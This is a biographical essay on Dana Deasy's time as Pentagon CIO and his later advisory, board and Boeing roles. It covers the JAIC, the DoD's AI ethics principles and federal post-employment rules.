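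Deasy expected data to be the first problem, and to come up "over and over again". The department often held several versions of the same information in different formats and did not know which was correct. James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how Deasy was ensuring that the department owned the data it collected. Deasy talked about formats and standards. When Langevin told him he had not answered the question, Deasy said the JAIC would have to settle ownership case by case and write policy from what it learned. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), includes this exchange.

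Deasy's plans for AI also depended on the enterprise cloud, which was to supply storage and computing power, including some close to troops in the field in case they lost their connection. JEDI's delays were therefore a problem for the JAIC as well. In 2020, while JEDI was held up in court, the JAIC turned to an Air Force cloud for its shared development platform.

Deasy used "culture" partly to mean the rules for approving software. The department was used to checking the security of a finished system, but developers keep changing an AI system after people start using it. The budget caused similar trouble because officials had to describe what they would buy years ahead, while Deasy said he was only trying to define the goal for the next 90 to 120 days. His case for flexibility is sound for small experiments, but flexibility also makes it harder for Congress to judge whether a programme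 has delivered what it paid for.

### Commercial products first

Deasy wanted the department to look for commercial products before building its own. He wrote that the department could hardly keep up with the pace of commercial AI, and that in many cases a commercial solution already existed. Such products usually needed further training on military data, and some problems would still need custom work. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee at his confirmation hearing that a single JAIC project might involve six or seven companies, from large firms to small startups.

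Porter was more cautious. She told the House subcommittee that commercial AI might not work well in military use, and that software trained on internet pictures generally did worse on drone or satellite images. AI was also easy to fool. Researchers at Berkeley had put tape on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Porter and Deasy did not contradict each other, but her examples suggest that adapting a commercial product for military use can be most of the work.

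Senator Dan Sullivan asked what Congress should do about companies such as Google that turned down Pentagon work but did business in China. Deasy replied that nearly every large technology supplier had some activity there. He proposed contracts that would keep the department's data and any systems built for it completely separate from a company's Chinese business.

### China, Russia and the case for speed

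Deasy's main argument for moving fast was that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI. He told the House subcommittee that these investments threatened to erode America's military advantage. Ten months later, Senator Joe Manchin asked him whether the AI strategy and the JAIC were enough to stop China from becoming the leading power in AI. Deasy said they were, but added that the department had to move with "more urgency" and that its leaders regularly pressed him for evidence of progress.

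He did not compare the countries' military AI. Porter said in 2018 that the United States led the wider field, mainly because of its universities and decades of public research funding, but was in danger of losing its lead. Her assessment supports continued investment, but it does not show that any particular system should go into service sooner. A military that rushes out unreliable software could lose some of the advantage it is trying to protect.

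The department's first AI strategy, which went to Congress in June 2018, was meant to address both speed and caution. Deasy (2019) described its five pillars: delivering AI for important missions, building shared tools and data, developing a skilled workforce, working with companies and allies, and leading in military ethics and AI safety.

### Deasy's account of safety

The Senate committee asked Deasy what the department needed in order to use AI safely and ethically in war. He answered that its existing structures and policies would largely serve, and described three safeguards:

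- **Testing.** The department already had a strong culture of testing and validation, and the JAIC was working on policies to make sure that every AI system went through it.
- **Training.** Service members would practise with a new system in realistic exercises until they were proficient.
- **Lawful use.** The military was used to operating within the law and with discipline, and would treat AI in the same way.

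He added that the department was working with allies, companies and standards bodies on international norms for military AI.

Testing was the weak point in this account, because an established culture of testing helps only if the tests suit the technology. RAND's researchers concluded two months later that methods for testing AI were nowhere near good enough to ensure its safety, especially in systems where a failure could kill people. Machine learning is hard to test because a system can do well on thousands of familiar cases and then fail on one that differs slightly from its training data, as the stop sign did. Porter had made the same point to Congress a year before Deasy's answer.

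Deasy said nothing about autonomous weapons or human control over the use of force at the House hearing, at his Senate confirmation hearing or in his written answers on AI. Nobody at either hearing asked him about them. The closest he came was his 2018 promise that AI would "empower, not replace, those who serve", which concerns the place of service members in general and does not specify which decisions a machine may make. On long-term safety, he said only that the JAIC was working with the Defense Innovation Board on principles that would cover "both short-term and long-term AI safety", without saying what the long-term risks were.

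Deasy's job partly explains the silence, because the Pentagon's policy office was in charge of a separate 2012 directive that already required autonomous weapons to let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. But the JAIC was moving closer to combat. In March 2019 General Shanahan described plans for a project on operations against rival powers, and that October Deasy wrote that the JAIC was working with the military services on AI "solutions that address lethality".

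### The five ethical principles

The Defense Innovation Board began work on AI principles in July 2018, after Google decided to leave Maven, according to Covington (2018). It sent its recommendations to the department on October 31, 2019, two days after Deasy's confirmation hearing. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles on February 24, 2020.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
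| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and can audit its data, design and methods |
| Reliable | Each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |

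The last principle went further than anything Deasy had told Congress about human control, but it did not specify how quickly an operator must be able to step in or which decisions always need a person.

Deasy did not write the principles, but he deserves some credit for supporting the work within his office. His part was mainly organisational. The board wrote the recommendations and Esper made the decision. The JAIC, under Deasy's office, advised the board and then became the focal point for putting the principles into practice. Deasy presented them to the press with General Shanahan.

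### After the CIO's office

In the defence law for fiscal 2021, Congress moved the JAIC from the CIO to the deputy secretary. The bill became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto, 19 days before Deasy left. The change addressed part of RAND's criticism by giving the JAIC a more powerful backer.

In December 2021 the Defense Department announced a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data officer's staff, and was fully running by June 2022. The merger put AI and data under one official, which fits Deasy's view that AI depends on data.

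The department kept the ethical principles after the JAIC ended and wrote them into its revised directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. It is less clear how much influence they have in 2026. That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for models without supplier limits on lawful military uses, and ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The five principles go beyond legality, since a system that is lawful to use may still be hard to audit or switch off.

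## Board seats and Boeing after 2021

Deasy left the Pentagon on January 20, 2021, and joined Boeing almost four years later. In between, he worked for several organisations at once, mostly as an adviser or board member. He became a senior adviser to the investment firm Brighton Park Capital in March 2021, according to its undated biography *Dana S. Deasy*. In April he joined Beacon Global Strategies, a national security consulting firm in Washington, and in July he became an adviser to SAIC, a large technology contractor.

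| Organisation | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Brighton Park Capital | Senior adviser | From March 2021 |
| Beacon Global Strategies | Adviser | From April 2021 |
| SAIC | Strategic Advisory Board | July 2021 to about September 2023 |
| SAIC | Director | From September 2023; end date unclear |
| Intangic, cyber insurance | Chairman | By March 2023 |
| Deutsche Bank's US holding company | Director | By about September 2023; other dates unclear |
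| Hypori, secure mobile access | Executive Board of Advisors | From January 2024 |
| Rebellion Defense, military software | Advisory board | Unclear |
| Anomali, cybersecurity | Advisory board | Unclear |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Adjunct professor | Start unclear; on his Boeing biography in 2026 |

Brighton Park Capital and Boeing both list Deasy's post as an adjunct professor, but neither names a department, a course or a starting date. Adjunct professors usually teach part-time. Beacon also describes him as a former executive in residence at Columbia University.

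The biographies from these years also make Deasy's earlier jobs sound larger than older records do. Beacon says BP's technology organisation had more than 10,000 employees and contractors and a $3.5 billion budget, but Deasy told InformationWeek in 2010 that he had found 4,200 people and a $3 billion budget. Beacon may have counted suppliers' workers or used figures from a later year. Beacon and Brighton Park Capital also credit him with managing more than $47 billion at the Pentagon, although he did not control most of that money.

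### Cyber insurance and secure phones

Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, reported in March that Deasy was chairman of Intangic, a London company that sells an unusual kind of insurance against cyberattacks, and would also advise its new underwriting business. The insurer AXA XL provided the financial backing, and the policy offered large public companies in Britain up to $15 million of cover.

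An ordinary cyber policy pays for losses that the customer can document, which may take months. Intangic's policy is "parametric", meaning that it pays when certain measurements cross set levels. Intangic promises to pay within days, with no claims adjuster, if both the amount of malicious activity aimed at the company and the subsequent fall in the company's value cross those levels. But the measurements in any parametric policy may not match the damage. A company could have an expensive breach without a large enough fall in value to trigger a payment. Intangic presented the product as an addition to conventional cover, which partly deals with this problem.

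Hypori's product is closer to Deasy's Pentagon work. It lets employees reach their employer's systems from a personal phone through a separate virtual device, so none of the employer's data stays on the phone. Hypori (2024) announced Deasy's appointment that January, along with those of a former head of US Special Operations Command, a retired British general and James Geurts, a former Navy acquisition chief. The company wanted their help tailoring its product to military users.

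### SAIC and Deutsche Bank

Science Applications International Corp. (SAIC) sells technology services to the US government and had about 26,000 employees when Deasy joined its new Strategic Advisory Board. The other two founding members, David Norquist and Ellen Lord, also came from the Pentagon. Norquist had been deputy secretary and had taken over the JEDI decision from Mark Esper, and Lord had been head of acquisition. Censer (2021) pointed out in *SAIC taps former DOD officials for new advisory board* that all three had only recently left the department.

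SAIC wanted the board's advice on customer priorities, acquisition policy, possible disruptions and new areas for growth. Deasy said he was happy to help, "especially with regard to how the company relates to its federal customers".

In September 2023 Deasy moved up to SAIC's board of directors, which then had 11 members. A company can ignore an adviser's opinions, but directors vote on its major decisions. Shareholders elect them to oversee the company, choose its chief executive, and check that managers are handling its finances and risks properly, but not to run the business from day to day. The law requires directors to act with care and to put the company's interests before their own. SAIC also put Deasy on the board's Risk Oversight Committee (SAIC, 2023), which suited his background in cybersecurity.

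Deasy's other large board seat was at DB USA Corporation, the holding company Deutsche Bank set up in July 2016 for most of its American operations. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required this structure, which gave American regulators a single local company to supervise, with its own capital and board. SAIC's biography of Deasy, apparently written when he became a director there, lists the Deutsche Bank seat as current.

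It is unclear whether Deasy left SAIC's board when he joined Boeing. SAIC's undated biography of him lists him as a director, and Boeing's announcement does not mention the seat. He would have had good reasons to leave, since both companies sell to the Pentagon and American antitrust law generally bars anyone from being an officer or director of two large competing companies. Whether that rule applied would depend on how much their businesses overlapped.

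### The rules for former defence officials

Former Pentagon officials may work for defence contractors, and many do. They know how the department makes decisions, which is valuable to a company like SAIC and is also the reason for the restrictions. The main federal rules when Deasy left were these:

- **Matters the official worked on.** Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a personal and substantial part. For matters that were merely under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years.
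- **Contact with the old department.** For one year, senior officials may not contact their former department on someone else's behalf to ask for official action.
- **Lobbying.** The fiscal 2018 NDAA, the same law that strengthened the CIO's powers, bars senior officials from lobbying the department for one or two years, depending on their rank.
- **Pay from a contractor.** Officials who made certain decisions on a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for a year.

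President Trump had also required his appointees to pledge not to lobby their old agencies for five years. He released them from the pledge at noon on January 20, 2021, the day Deasy left. It would otherwise have bound Deasy until January 2026, into his second year at Boeing. Because it covered only lobbying, it would not have stopped him from taking the job.

Most of these rules limit what former officials may say to the government but let them advise companies in private. SAIC said its advisory board advises the company's own leaders, which the rules generally allow even within six months of an official leaving office. Censer reported the three appointments without alleging any breach. By the time Deasy joined Boeing, the one-year and two-year limits had expired, leaving only the permanent ban on specific matters.

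### Deasy on the Pentagon, looking back

The fullest account of Deasy's views from these years is an interview on Building the Base, a podcast about business and national security. The hosts mention the war between Israel and Hamas, and Deasy talks about helping young companies, so it was recorded between October 2023 and his move to Boeing. The conversation was friendly. One host, Lauren Bedula, worked at Beacon, and the other, Geurts, served with Deasy on Hypori's advisory board.

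Deasy said he had never considered government service before the White House called him in February 2018. In his experience, people who start out in corporate technology don't meet anyone from government. He said he arrived at the Pentagon knowing nothing about how government worked, and that learning this was harder than learning the department's technology. Nobody had taught him how Congress authorises and then appropriates money.

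Soon after arriving at the Pentagon, Deasy suggested that the department could surely move $1 billion of its more than $40 billion in yearly technology spending to new digital projects. His colleagues looked horrified, because Congress had already decided what the money was for. The 2018 budget was finished and the 2019 budget nearly finished. In a company, he said, he would have taken a business case to the chief executive and the finance chief and got an answer. At the Pentagon, he had to persuade officials inside the building, then committee staff and individual senators.

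The second obstacle was procurement. Deasy said, for example, that after he had found money for the JAIC, he still had to begin the long process of choosing companies to work with. He thought the rules were good for fairness and thoroughness, but said that "acquisition process does not equal speed". He blamed habits that the department had formed when buying ships and aircraft and now applied to small pieces of software. The JAIC example was all he said about AI in the interview, and he did not return to the questions about testing and human control that his answers to Congress had left open.

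Deasy attributed the department's old systems to the independence of its units. Geurts said the Navy had 261 unclassified networks when he arrived, and perhaps twice as many networks in all. Deasy replied that no one in the Navy could order everyone to change at once, since a ship's captain is responsible for the readiness of that ship and has authority to match. The same is true of an Army base. He admired that independence and wanted to keep it, but thought the department would never move fast while each unit decided for itself. At BP he had solved a similar problem by taking control of all the technology staff and then giving some of that control back, but he offered no equivalent for the military.

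He described the start of the pandemic as evidence that the Pentagon could move quickly. The department put more than a million people on a common system for working from home in 60 to 75 days. He said colleagues would have stopped him at the first slide if he had proposed this in normal times. This shows what people can do when they agree on the goal, but a temporary system built in an emergency is a less useful model for ordinary purchases.

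Deasy had four pieces of advice for start-ups that want to sell to the Pentagon:

1. Learn the customer's problem before pitching a product. He estimated that only about one company in ten had started a meeting by describing what he was trying to do.
2. Be willing to turn work down. If several armed services want a small company's product at the same time, their demands can crush it.
3. Explain to investors how long a purchase takes. He also thought the department owed companies a realistic timetable.
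4. Don't exaggerate. Companies told him they were working with "the Department of the Navy" when they were helping one small base.

He was advising companies of this kind at the time, so he had an interest in their success. But the second and fourth points would reduce a start-up's sales in the short run, so they are more convincing than a general call for the Pentagon to buy more from small firms.

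On recruitment, Deasy described a programme that brought cybersecurity students in for a week, including time at Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. He said that by Friday they were asking where to sign up. He did not expect them to stay five or six years and thought it would be fine if they moved back and forth between government and industry. He did not say how many joined.

### The Boeing appointment

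Boeing (2025) announced on January 3, 2025 that it had elected Deasy chief information digital officer, its version of a CIO, effective December 31, 2024. He succeeded Susan Doniz, who left in late 2024. He reports to Kelly Ortberg, the chief executive, and sits on the company's Executive Council.

The announcement described Deasy's Pentagon post as his most recent job, and Boeing's biography of him goes straight from the Pentagon to Boeing. Independent reports, including *Boeing Names Former DoD CIO Dana Deasy as Information Chief* (Baker, 2025), repeated this account. It is accurate if it refers only to full-time executive posts, but it omits four years in which he advised a contractor and then joined its board.

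When Deasy arrived, Ortberg, who had become chief executive the previous summer, was trying to change Boeing's culture after serious failures in manufacturing quality. Ortberg told investors in October 2024 that "the trust in our company has eroded". Manufacturing Dive reported that in November 2023 LockBit, a ransomware group with links to Russia, published files stolen from Boeing in a cyberattack. The attackers got in through CitrixBleed, a flaw in widely used remote-access equipment that let intruders take over a session after a legitimate user had logged in.

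Deasy's job appears to have grown since then. His biography as of May 2026 lists several duties that Boeing had not mentioned at first.

| Area | January 2025 announcement | Biography in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Yes | Yes |
| Information security | Yes | Yes, as "cybersecurity" |
| Data and analytics | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Not listed | Yes |
| Physical security | Not listed | Yes |
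| Fire protection | Not listed | Yes |
| Support for programmes that earn revenue from technology and data | Not listed | Yes |

Physical security and fire protection look like a real expansion, because they involve protecting factories and the people in them. The part of his title that had read "Information Technology & Data Analytics" became "Information Digital Technology & Security" to match. The addition of AI may be partly a change of wording, because Ortberg had already mentioned AI when he announced the appointment, as one reason the technology team would matter to Boeing's safety and quality goals.

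Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (December 2025) names two other executives as the leaders of its AI work worldwide: Abhi Seth, the chief AI and data officer, and Vishwa Uddanwadiker, the chief AI officer. Its founding principle is that technology should "enhance human capability, not replace it". Deasy told Congress in 2018 that AI would empower service members and not replace them, but this idea is common in corporate AI policies, so the similarity isn't evidence that he wrote Boeing's.

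Boeing's largest AI announcement of 2025 came in September, when Boeing and the data company Palantir agreed to use Palantir's Foundry software across Boeing's defence factories and programmes. The aim was to combine data from separate systems and standardise its analysis across sites. Deasy had faced the same problem of scattered data at the Pentagon, and data analytics is part of his job at Boeing. But the agreement belonged to the company's defence division, and his part in it, if any, is unclear.

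Deasy still held the post in May 2026. Neither the announcement nor the biography gives a budget, staff size or target for his work, so his results at Boeing cannot yet be compared with the savings he reported at BP.
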